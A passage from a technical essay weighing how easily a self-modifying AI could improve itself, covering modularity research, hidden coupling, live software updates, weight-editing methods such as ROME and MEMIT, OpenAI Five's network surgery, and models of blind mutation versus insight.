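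The same arithmetic applies to an AI with ten modules and ten candidate versions of each. If the modules are completely independent, the AI can find the best version of each separately, in 100 tests. If the modules all interact with each other, it may have to test all 10^10 combinations. At one test a second, 100 tests would take less than two minutes, and 10^10 would take more than 300 years. This is again only an illustration, since real systems fall between the two extremes.

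The saving also depends on the clicks, because independent dials wouldn't help a burglar who learned only at the end whether the door opened. For a memory module, the equivalent of a click would be a memory test whose score reliably predicts how well the whole AI will do. Hal Finney asked for something like this in the 2008 thread when he wondered what a "better" memory algorithm would be. Without such a test, the AI has to judge each new module by running the complete system. That still takes only 100 tests if the modules are independent, but each test is likely to be slower and harder to interpret.

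### Too little modularity and too much

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model, which covers the range from complete independence between parts to complete interaction. A system has N parts, each in state 0 or state 1. Each part's contribution to performance depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, with a separate number for each combination of the K + 1 states. The system's performance is the average of the N contributions.

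If K is 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, and anyone who changes one part at a time and keeps the improvements will reach the best possible design. As K rises, this search gets stuck more often at "local peaks", which are designs that no single change can improve even though better ones exist.

In the extreme case, every part affects every other, so changing one part gives all the contributions new random values. A design is a local peak if it beats the N designs that differ from it in one part, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 30 parts there are about 1.07 billion designs, of which about 35 million are local peaks. A search that makes one change at a time stops at the first peak it reaches.

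Kauffman placed the interactions in his model at random. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, combined it with Simon's idea of near decomposability. Their main simulation had 30 decisions in five groups, with strong interactions inside each group and a few weak ones between groups. The simulated designers didn't know about these groups. They divided the decisions into equal modules of their own, which might not match the groups.

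In each round, every module's team picked one of its decisions at random and considered reversing it. Each team made the change if it would improve its own module's performance, without checking the effect on the other modules. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

Average performance reached 0.680 with five modules that matched the real groups, and 0.663 with everything in a single module. With 30 modules of one decision each, it improved little after the tenth round and then fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Designs chosen at random would average about 0.5.

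The 30-module design did badly because each team ignored how its decision affected the others. When one team made an improvement, it made another team's current choice worse. That team then changed its decision, which disturbed the first team again. In individual runs, performance rose and fell in waves.

The single-module design had a milder problem. It considered only one change per round, while the five-module design considered five. After 1,000 rounds, it reached 0.685, slightly above what the five-module design reached in 100. In this simulation, having too few modules mostly slowed improvement. An AI could make up some of the lost time by testing different changes on many copies of itself at once, although changes that help separately might not help together.

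The divisions didn't have to be exactly right. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as the one with five, with no statistically significant differences, but designs with ten or more did significantly worse.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten competing systems copy modules from one another, much as an AI might combine the best parts of several successors. The five-module design now reached 0.718, while the designs with 15 and 30 modules still improved only slightly on their starting points. Each excess module lowered performance by an average of 0.0075, and each missing module lowered it by 0.0059. The researchers concluded that designers who don't know the true structure should err towards integration. Having too many modules was better than having too few only when systems copied modules without making any other changes.

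These results count against the second premise, where the commenter assumed that the more modular a system is, the easier it is to change. In the simulation, the most modular design was the hardest to improve because it separated parts that depended on each other. An AI would do better with a moderate number of modules, divided in roughly the right places.

The simulation is an abstract model of decisions in a firm, with random numbers for performance, so the exact figures mean little for software. Its teams were also unusually short-sighted. An AI that builds a complete successor and tests all of it before accepting a change would notice when an improvement to one module harmed another. Like the single-module design, it would improve slowly but wouldn't keep cycling through the same designs.

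### Improvements that need several changes at once

Even a well-divided system can miss improvements if it changes only one module at a time. Suppose X+1 returns each memory together with an estimate of how reliable it is. The present planner can't use the estimates and wastes time reading them. A new planner could make excellent use of them, but does badly without them. The scores might look like this:

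| | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory (X) | 10 | 7 |
| New memory (X+1) | 8 | 15 |

An AI that starts with both old modules and accepts only single changes that raise its score will stay at 10. This is a local peak in the NK model.

The AI can also test modules in pairs, but the number of tests grows quickly. With ten modules and ten versions of each, testing one module at a time takes 100 tests. There are 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of versions, so testing every pair takes 4,500 tests. Testing every group of three takes 120,000. An AI that knew why a planner would benefit from reliability estimates could go straight to the right pair.

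Manufacturers have had the same difficulty. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak describe research by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) on makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto computer chips. Leading firms struggled when an innovation required radical changes to the product's architecture, the way its parts fit together. Henderson and Clark argued that this happened because designs tend to reflect the organisations that produce them, and organisations change slowly.

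An AI would inherit its first modules from human teams, so the module boundaries might suit those teams better than they suit the AI. The AI could redraw the boundaries, but that would be a large coordinated change, which is hard to reach in small steps. Installing such a change is easier than finding it, since Kitsune and successors both allow any number of changes at once.

### Hidden coupling

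Somebody could list the dependencies described so far. The planner's reliance on receiving the oldest memory first is harder to deal with because it would not appear in any description of the memory module.

Gabriel and Goldman, in *Conscientious Software*, describe a similar problem in spacecraft. Engineers divide a spacecraft into subsystems and devices in what seems the natural way. But spinning up a disk drive also draws on the power supply, adds to the load on the cooling system, and can turn the spacecraft because the drive acts as a gyroscope. Nobody would put these effects in the interface of a storage device. Software modules on one computer likewise share its memory and processor time. If X+1 finds better memories but needs twice as much working memory, it could slow down a module that never calls it.

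Intel's Itanium processor had extensive hidden coupling, as Ethiraj and Levinthal recount from a press report. A team of up to 500 people divided the chip's functions into modules and worked on them separately. When the chief designer first fitted the modules together in 1996, they took up far more space than Intel could afford to manufacture. A new manufacturing process mostly solved that problem. The engineers then began speeding up the slowest signals, which limited the speed of the whole chip. Many of these small changes upset the timing in other modules, so a change to one module could create work for several hundred other people.

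Writing better interfaces, the usual remedy, helps only to a limited extent. Gabriel and Goldman note that many failures at Tandem Computers, which made unusually reliable machines, came from mistakes in the specifications. They also argue that thorough testing can miss interactions, because tests can run every line of a program without trying the combination of paths that causes an error.

Specifying more in the interface creates a different problem. In his index program, Parnas specified the order in which one module would list the shifted lines. He later called this a design error, because the other modules could have worked without that guarantee, and it ruled out a simpler version of the program that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start. The designer of a memory module faces the same choice. If the interface guarantees that the oldest memory comes first, X+1 can't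 change the order, but if it guarantees no order, the planner may come to rely on the existing one anyway.

An AI that modifies itself has access to all the code that uses X, whereas a company that sells a software component usually can't see its customers' code. The AI can therefore correct the planner at the same time as it installs X+1. It can also test for hidden dependencies. If it shuffles the order of retrieved memories during testing, any code that relies on the order is likely to fail before the upgrade. Neither method would find every hidden dependency, but both should lower the probability p in the earlier model.

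### What modularity costs

The third premise was that extremely modular systems are inefficient. Parnas had already raised this worry about his own design. Control passes between its modules constantly, rather than only a few times as in the conventional design, because a module must call the storage module to get even a single character. Each call takes a little time, and Parnas expected his design to be much slower if programmers implemented it naively.

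Parnas proposed keeping modules in the code that people write and removing them from the code that the machine runs. A tool could copy the storage module's instructions into the places that use them, so that no call takes place. He pointed out that his two designs could produce the same running program and differ only in the versions that people use to understand and change it.

Whole-program compilation, which a commenter raised in the 2008 thread, applies this idea to an entire program. The compiler can remove calls, discard unnecessary checks and store data wherever suits the program as a whole.

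A self-modifying AI can replace X by editing the memory module in its source code, where the modules still exist, then recompiling everything and installing the result as a successor. This requires the AI to keep its source code and have a compiler, which adds little burden. Gabriel and Goldman proposed that programs should carry all their source code anyway, along with the code for testing it.

Parnas saw that this arrangement makes it harder to change the running program directly. He recommended that the machine store the versions of a program together, with another program to translate between them. If an AI recompiles and restarts to make a change, the compiler does most of this translation.

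The overhead is greater if the AI replaces individual parts while it runs, because the boundaries between parts then have to survive in the compiled program. Hayden and colleagues measured how much three live-update systems slow a program between updates. Programs using Kitsune ran between 2.2% faster and 2.35% slower than normal, a range small enough to be measurement noise. Two earlier systems, Ginseng and UpStare, slowed some of the same programs by as much as 18.4% and 41.6%, respectively.

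Ginseng adds indirection to function calls and data access, and leaves spare space in data structures in case a later version needs it. UpStare specially compiles the entire program so that it can reconstruct what the program was doing when an update arrived. Both add overhead the whole time the program runs, although updates are rare. Kitsune lets the compiler optimise as usual and does almost all its extra work during updates.

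These figures measure the overhead of being able to update a running program, which isn't quite the same as the overhead of modularity. But they do show that the overhead depends heavily on how engineers make a program updatable, and that it can be close to zero for ordinary servers.

A larger slowdown might still be worth accepting. In the earlier illustration, a change with two dependencies needed 1.1 attempts on average and a change with fifty needed 13. Suppose modularity cut the number of dependencies from fifty to two but made every attempt take 41.6% longer, the worst figure for UpStare. Each success would then take as long as 1.6 of the original attempts instead of 13, so the modular system would still improve itself about eight times as fast.

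A better argument for the third premise is that designers who give a module a general-purpose interface lose whatever they could have gained by fitting it closely to its neighbours, and no compiler can recover that loss. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite the view in product design that modular structures suit cases where flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. If the first company to build a powerful AI did so by making all the parts fit one another exactly, that AI might be both better than its modular rivals and harder to change.

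But the builders of an early AI would have to change it too. They would go through many versions before one worked, and large teams would have to work on it without constantly breaking one another's code. Parnas originally recommended modules for this reason, which the commenter left out when arguing from efficiency. Builders who care about performance still need a way to achieve it, so they have a strong reason to keep at least the source code modular.

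That reasoning applies only to the parts of an AI that have source code in this sense. When developers train all the weights of a neural network together, they don't compile a modular version into a tangled one, so the AI has no modular version to edit.

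## Whether a neural network has parts that can be replaced

How well the commenter's comparison with brain surgery fits a present-day AI system depends on which component somebody wants to change. There are five:

- the scaffold around the network;
- the training code, which adjusts the weights;
- the data, which are the texts and other examples used in training;
- the architecture, which is the plan of the network (how many layers of units it has, how wide they are and how they connect);
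- the weights themselves.

People write or collect everything on this list except the weights, so they can edit one piece directly. But a change to the training code, data or architecture usually improves the network only after more training has changed the weights.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes updates to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and updates to the network as slower but more stable. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), as changes move from an agent's notes and tools towards its weights, a lesson can influence more decisions but becomes harder to trace or undo. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also found that practical products mostly change the parts that people can inspect.

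### Why the weights are tangled

After each batch of examples, the training code calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Nothing in this procedure keeps the weights for one skill separate from those for another.

The units of a network are called neurons. Each one combines the numbers it receives, according to its weights, and passes on a single number. Many neurons have several functions, so an AI may not be able to replace a skill just by finding the right neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code and proper names, depending on the context.

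In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation they call superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. It does this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

Suppose a network has to represent three features with two neurons. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' outputs by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks then turn negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present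 together, both of their readings fall to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are present at the same time.

In this example the first neuron takes part in all three features, so altering it to improve one would disturb the other two. A feature's direction would be a better unit to replace than a neuron, if somebody could find it.

Like the small models in Elhage's study, real networks contain some neurons with a single clear meaning and others with mixed meanings. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition probably carries over to real networks, but they were much less certain that its exact geometry does.

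### Changing one fact

Researchers can deliberately make some very small changes even in a tangled network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed single facts in language models with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a small network called an MLP processes each word's vector separately.

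The researchers used causal tracing to find where a model keeps a fact. They ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They left the first run unchanged. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored the vector from the first run at one layer and one word. If "Seattle" came back, the restored vector carried information about the fact.

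Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that word, the MLPs contributed much more than attention did. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last word of the subject's name.

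ROME treats the second half of such an MLP as a table in which the network looks things up. A weight matrix W (a grid of weights) receives a vector k, the key, and returns another vector, the value. The key roughly stands for the subject, and the value for what the network knows about it. An edit then takes three steps:

1. Compute the key. The researchers put about 50 short random texts before the subject's name, recorded the vector that reached W each time, and took the average.
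2. Compute the target value v. They searched for a vector that, if the MLP returned it, would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalised changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower if it moves to Paris.
3. Replace W with a new matrix W′ that returns v for the key k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Of all the matrices that return v for k, W′ changes the values for ordinary keys the least.

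The formula also gives the size of the disturbance. For another key q, the value changes by (v − Wk) times the number (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). When q equals k, that number is 1, so the network stores the new fact exactly. For most other keys, it isn't zero. For example, if C is the identity matrix and the two keys have equal length and lie 60 degrees apart, the number is 0.5, so the second subject receives half of the change meant for the first.

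The researchers tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the question. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the unedited model preferred the correct answer 83.0% of the time and the edited models 78.9%. After ordinary training on only the new statement, the figure was 10.3%.

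So a single careful edit did little damage, and the damage fell where the formula predicts it, on subjects with similar keys.

### Consequences that don't follow

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) calls these changes "ripple effects". A model edited to place Rome in France should also place the Colosseum in France and change the language it says Romans speak. Editing a fact about a well-known subject generally requires more of these changes than editing one about an obscure subject.

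When a program stores Rome's country in one place and looks it up as needed, changing that entry also changes every result that depends on it. A language model may store many of those results separately. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT," which introduced the editing method ROME, found that even a fact and its reverse need two edits. ROME's successor, MEMIT, also has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

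*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers a partial explanation. For each fact, one can compute the direction of change in the weights that would make the model more confident of it. An edit to one fact tends to spread to another if their directions are similar, even if the second fact should stay the same. In the study, some edits spread too far, some went wrong when a question contained a negation, and some failed when the question was in another language.

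For a self-modifying AI, this is a worse form of the hidden coupling in ordinary software. The AI would have to find both the facts that changed by accident and the facts that should have changed but didn't.

### Knowing where a fact is stored

ROME edits a middle layer because that is where causal tracing located facts on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing can also guide the choice of layer for individual facts. If it can, then when tracing places a fact at layer 17, editing layer 17 should work better than editing layer 6.

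The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

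Edits nearly always worked, with average success above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this success is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is a part with a location. If an edit works at almost any layer, it may be overriding the stored fact somewhere in the network's computation instead of replacing it.

Hase and colleagues did find tracing informative for one type of edit, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

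An AI that wanted to edit its own weights would therefore need to know both where information is and what a change at each place would do. Causal tracing doesn't show the effects of such changes.

### Thousands of edits in a row

A self-improving AI would need to make many changes, each to a network that earlier changes had altered. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested the effect of such changes by applying up to 1,000 edits, one after another, to GPT-J and a smaller model.

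With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but from the start the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some of its ability at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, came a single "disabling edit", after which the model lost nearly all the earlier edits, could no longer do the language tasks, and new facts could no longer be added reliably. On average, disabling edits moved the weights of the edited layer about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did.

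This resembles the commenter's dead AI, and it came from a method that damages very little when someone uses it once.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), avoids some of the accumulation by storing many facts in one calculation and spreading the change over several layers. It handled about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time. The basic change to a weight matrix is RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the differences between the target values and the current ones, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number the user chooses. A larger number protects old facts better but stores new ones less exactly. Researchers still study MEMIT as the representative of this family of methods, as in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), but it too breaks down when applied repeatedly.

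Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced the breakdown to a feedback loop. Write ‖W‖ for the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the simplest version of the method, where C is the identity matrix, each edit changes this size as follows:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value v is longer than the old value Wk. In the experiments it usually was, and the difference increased with the size of the matrix. Larger weights led to longer target values, which led to larger weights, so the matrix grew roughly exponentially until the network stopped working.

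Their remedy takes one line of code. Before each edit, it shrinks or stretches v to a standard length measured on the unedited network. They tested it with 20,877 edits from the same collection of false statements that ROME's makers had used, one at a time:

| Model | New facts stored, MEMIT | New facts stored, with fixed length | Neighbouring facts correct before editing | Neighbouring facts correct afterwards, with fixed length |
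|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| GPT-J | 49% | 99% | 84% | 61% |

The fixed length clearly prevents the collapse. But the scores in the last column still indicate heavy damage, because the test compares two answers and even a ruined network gets about half the questions right by chance. On a different set of questions, the edited Llama model did as well on unrelated facts as the original. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meng and colleagues had already found that those questions rarely detect damage. The questions cover facts of all kinds, while an edit mostly harms facts about similar subjects.

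Other recent methods last about as long. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined two that still work after 20,000 edits made in batches of 100. Both rescale each edit using running averages from all the edits so far, and both collapse without this step. With it, early edits made later ones more successful. The researchers think this happens because the averages become more accurate over time, which keeps the changes small and nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere less.

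These two methods did much worse in Liu and colleagues' one-at-a-time test, storing only 60% and 65% of the new facts in Llama3-8B. How long an edited network lasts evidently depends a good deal on how researchers apply the edits and what they measure.

General ability has held up better. In *HiEdit* (2026), models edited with older methods lost much of their ability at most general tasks after 5,000 edits, while those edited with the new method kept most scores close to the original after 10,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also tested mathematics and programming over 10,000 edits, and its method preserved these abilities better than earlier methods did. Both papers tested their own methods.

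Within about two years, the number of edits a network could withstand rose from hundreds to around 20,000. That is fast progress on a problem that looked fundamental in 2024. But every edit changed a fact. The ROME paper notes that it did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and none of these experiments replaced a procedure, such as the way a network searches its memory. If algorithm X is spread through the weights, there is no single key to look up and no target value to insert.

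### Parts designed to come off

Developers can also add parts to a network that are meant to be replaced. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they train for one purpose while leaving the original weights unchanged. A common kind adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the network uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. ROME's change has the same form, but B has one column and A has one row.

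Subtracting BA restores the original network exactly, so the network works without the adapter. But the adapter may stop working if somebody retrains the network.

Some networks contain several subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. If developers train the experts and the router together, no expert is assigned a specific job, even though the design looks modular. Developers can instead train the experts separately, perhaps one on medicine and one on law, so that they know what each is for and can retrain one without changing the other. The router and any layers the experts share must still work with the retrained expert.

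Merging combines skills in one network without keeping a boundary between them. Developers train two copies of a network on different tasks, then add both sets of changes to the original weights. The merged network is no larger than either copy and may do both tasks. But each set of changes affects every input, so changes that improve one task can worsen the other. Developers can't upgrade one skill by replacing a part of the merged network, although they can go back to the separate copies and merge again.

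Adapters and separately trained experts keep what developers add separate from the rest of the system. But most of the system's ability usually remains in the large shared network, whose parts are as hard to separate as before.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

The commenter's image is surgery, and the AI company OpenAI used that word for changes it made to a network in the middle of its training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the network, OpenAI Five, which learned the team computer game Dota 2 by playing against itself. OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat the world champions shortly before training ended.

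During those ten months the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers kept improving what the network could observe and do. Many of these changes altered the network's shape, so the old weights no longer fitted. Retraining from scratch each time would have been safe but far too expensive.

They instead converted the old network into one of the new shape that played equally well, then continued training. To widen a layer, they gave the new neurons random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the next layer ignored the new neurons and the network behaved exactly as before. Further training changed these zero weights wherever the new neurons were useful. They added new inputs in the same way. For example, to give the network information about when certain events in the game would occur, they started the weights on that information at zero.

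This change can be made without knowing what any existing weight does, because it can be proved from the form of the change that the network's behaviour will stay the same.

The proof didn't cover a change the researchers made in August 2018, when they doubled the width of the network's main layer and increased the total number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. Because that layer feeds its output back into itself, setting the new weights to zero would have left the new neurons permanently identical. The researchers instead used small random weights, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably reduce the network's skill.

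Changes to the game's rules or to the available actions required another method. When the researchers first let the network control an action that ordinary code had handled, it used the action badly. It then adapted the rest of its strategy to games in which everyone misused that action, and its overall skill dropped. The researchers solved this by introducing such changes in a small share of the practice games and gradually increasing the share. If skill fell, they went back and increased the share more slowly.

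The researchers mostly could not remove things, since the network might depend on them in unknown ways. They kept obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values.

Berner and colleagues count more than twenty successful operations, or about one every two weeks, along with many unsuccessful ones. To estimate how much time these saved, they trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch with the final design, which took two months. Twenty such restarts would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they call this comparison naive because they would have made fewer changes if each had taken two months.

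Surgery also left the patched network levelling off below what the same design could achieve when trained from scratch. Rerun, the version trained from scratch, used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### Retraining as recompiling

The nearest thing to source code for a set of weights is the training code, data and architecture that produced them, and retraining is like compiling. An AI that could run its own training could therefore change itself by changing these components, which are reasonably modular, without editing any weights directly.

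| Component | Can someone change one piece separately? | What has to happen before the change has its full effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Yes, as in other software | A restart at most |
| Training code | Yes | Training |
| Data | Yes, but deleting a text doesn't delete what the network learned from it | Training |
| Architecture | Yes, but the old weights may no longer fit | Surgery and more training, or training from scratch |
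| Weights | Single facts, with side effects, but not yet a whole skill | Nothing further |

The commenter's description of the brain as a mass of interconnected systems thus fits the weights quite well but the other components poorly. Most of what makes the system intelligent is in the weights, however, so an AI can't just work on the components that are easy to change. Agents that rewrite only their scaffold are limited to the gains they can get from using the same network better.

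Retraining is also less predictable than compiling. A compiler preserves the behaviour of unchanged modules, but training a network on new data for one skill can shift every weight and unintentionally alter other skills. The entire network therefore needs testing after even a small change to the training recipe.

The larger difference is time. Rerun took two months, about 130,000 times as long as the 40 seconds that the data store Redis needed to restart. Computers have become faster since 2019, but developers have also made their networks much larger. If every improvement required a full training run, that alone would make progress slow, as the commenter forecast, even if no AIs died. A developer or an AI with enough computers could train many candidates at once, which would allow more attempts but wouldn't shorten any of them.

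Some changes to a network take less work, and developers can undo those that fail. When a change to OpenAI Five failed, the researchers went back to an earlier version of the weights. The network trained for only 180 of nearly 300 days. Restarts and reversals took up the rest, though some of these had ordinary causes such as crashes.

An AI in this position would probably do what the OpenAI researchers did, making small changes to the existing network for as long as they helped and retraining from scratch only occasionally. Its speed would then depend on how long the patched network kept improving before it fell too far behind what a newly trained one could achieve, as OpenAI Five had within ten months.

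## What blind mutation and selection can and cannot find

An AI that can install changes to itself still has to find changes worth installing. Yudkowsky answered the 2008 objection by saying that, unlike evolution, an AI with insight would not look for them by random testing. He assumed that random testing is a poor method. It often is, but how poor depends on the size of the changes, how many are needed together, and where the search starts.

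### What "blind" means

Mutations are blind in the sense that they don't become more likely when they would be useful. A cold climate, for example, doesn't make mutations for thick fur more common. Some kinds of mutation are still much more common than others. Selection isn't random, because thick fur helps animals survive the cold.

Evolution differs from pure guessing because a population keeps the mutations that worked, and each new mutation alters a design that already contains many useful ones. A burglar trying combinations on a well-made safe rules out only one with each failure, so his thousandth attempt is hardly more likely to succeed than his first.

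Evolution also differs from gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Changes made by gradient descent aren't blind, because the training code calculates their direction first. But the calculation is reliable only near the current weights and doesn't explain why a change helps, so gradient descent still falls well short of insight.

| Method | Where each attempt starts | What determines the change |
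|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | Anywhere | Chance |
| Mutation and selection | A design that survived earlier tests | Chance |
| Gradient descent | The present weights | The calculated slope of the error |
| Design with insight | Any design the designer can think of | Knowledge of what the parts do |

Few self-modifying programs have been completely blind. EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s, and today's agents get their edits from a language model. Both propose changes that are more likely to help than random ones.

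### Why large random changes almost never help

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a simple model of blind mutation in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). He treated an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point at distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

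With one trait, about half of all small mutations help. With many traits, nearly every direction leads mostly sideways. If θ is the angle between the mutation and the direct line to the best point, the square of the new distance is z² + r² − 2zr cos θ. This is smaller than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. For a random direction in a space with many dimensions, cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

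1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose r/2z is 0.1, so that a mutation moves the organism by one fifth of its distance from the best point. With 100 traits, r√n/2z is 1, and about 16% of mutations help. With 10,000 traits, r√n/2z is 10, and the chance that a mutation helps falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is too small for a helpful mutation of this size to turn up in any practical amount of time.

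Smaller mutations have much better odds. With 10,000 traits, reducing a mutation to a tenth of its size brings its chance of helping back to 16%, though each success gains less. If the search always uses the best step size and keeps only improvements, the average attempt removes about 0.2/n of the remaining distance, where n is the number of traits. Halving the distance takes about 3.4n attempts, which is 340 for 100 traits and 34,000 for 10,000. Someone who knew the right direction could do it in one step. In this model, blindness makes the search much slower but not hopeless, multiplying the work by roughly the number of traits.

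Fisher's model assumes that all traits matter equally and that every mutation affects all of them. Real organisms can do better than this model predicts, because a mutation may affect only some traits. If an animal is well adapted except in 100 traits of one organ, a mutation that changes only that organ has the chance of helping that the model gives for n = 100, however many other traits the animal has. The model also has a single best point and no other peaks, which makes the search look easier than it usually is.

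### Changes that only work together

Blind search does worst when an improvement needs several changes that are useless separately. Suppose it needs three particular changes, and each has a 0.001 chance of occurring in any trial. If all three have to occur in the same trial, the search needs about 10⁹ trials on average. If each change raises the score on its own, the search can collect them one at a time, in about 3,000 trials. An AI that tests one version of itself a minute would take about 1,900 years in the first case and two days in the second.

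In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described how natural selection accumulates genes that depend on one another. If gene B is useful only in combination with gene A, selection won't favour B until A has become common, and it won't favour a gene C that needs both until both are common. Stronger selection can speed up each stage, but the stages still have to come in order. He thought this explained why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species.

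His other example was the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are efficient, and evolution did produce one in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. But they are extremely rare in living things because few of the stages between no wheel and a complete one are useful. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build towards it.

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears. If a mutation raises an organism's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is only about 2s. When it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, which would take about 875 generations.

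An AI wouldn't share this last handicap. It could test each altered copy, keep every improvement the tests detected and use it immediately. Even an AI that changed itself at random would therefore waste far fewer good mutations than evolution does. Random testing could be faster than evolution for this reason, though some improvements would still require several simultaneous changes.

### Random edits to working software

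The fourth premise of the 2008 comment was that a mind operating on itself would leave behind more dead AIs than live ones. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured something similar for ordinary software. They made many copies of 22 programs, 14 of them in everyday use, and made one random edit to each copy. Each edit deleted a piece of code, copied a piece to a random place, or swapped two pieces. They made at least 200 edits of each kind per program, all in code that the program's tests ran. A copy counted as working if it passed every test.

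On average, 36.8% of the edited copies still worked, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

Poor tests could inflate these figures by letting broken programs through, and there is some sign that they did. The survival rate was 43.7% for the everyday programs, whose tests covered well under half of their code on average, and 26.7% for four small sorting programs with complete coverage. But Schulte and colleagues examined 35 surviving copies of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Any algorithm can be written in many ways, some only one edit apart, and most of the copies differed from the original in harmless ways, such as the spacing of the output or the value of a variable that nothing used later.

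Random editing produces nearly twice as many broken programs as working ones, which is a much better ratio than most programmers would probably guess.

The chance that every edit is harmless falls quickly if nobody tests between edits. If each edit independently has a 36.8% chance of being harmless, the chance that ten are all harmless is about one in 22,000. A search that tests after each edit and discards the failures needs about 27 attempts to collect ten harmless edits. The researchers used this method on a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and produced versions 250 edits away from the original that still passed all the tests.

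An edit that leaves a program working rarely makes it better. Harmless edits can still help a search leave the kind of local peak found in the NK model, by moving it to equally good programs from which it can try other improvements. They can also fix bugs by accident. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 working variants of each, without using the test that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed that test, though the test is still needed to identify which variant to keep.

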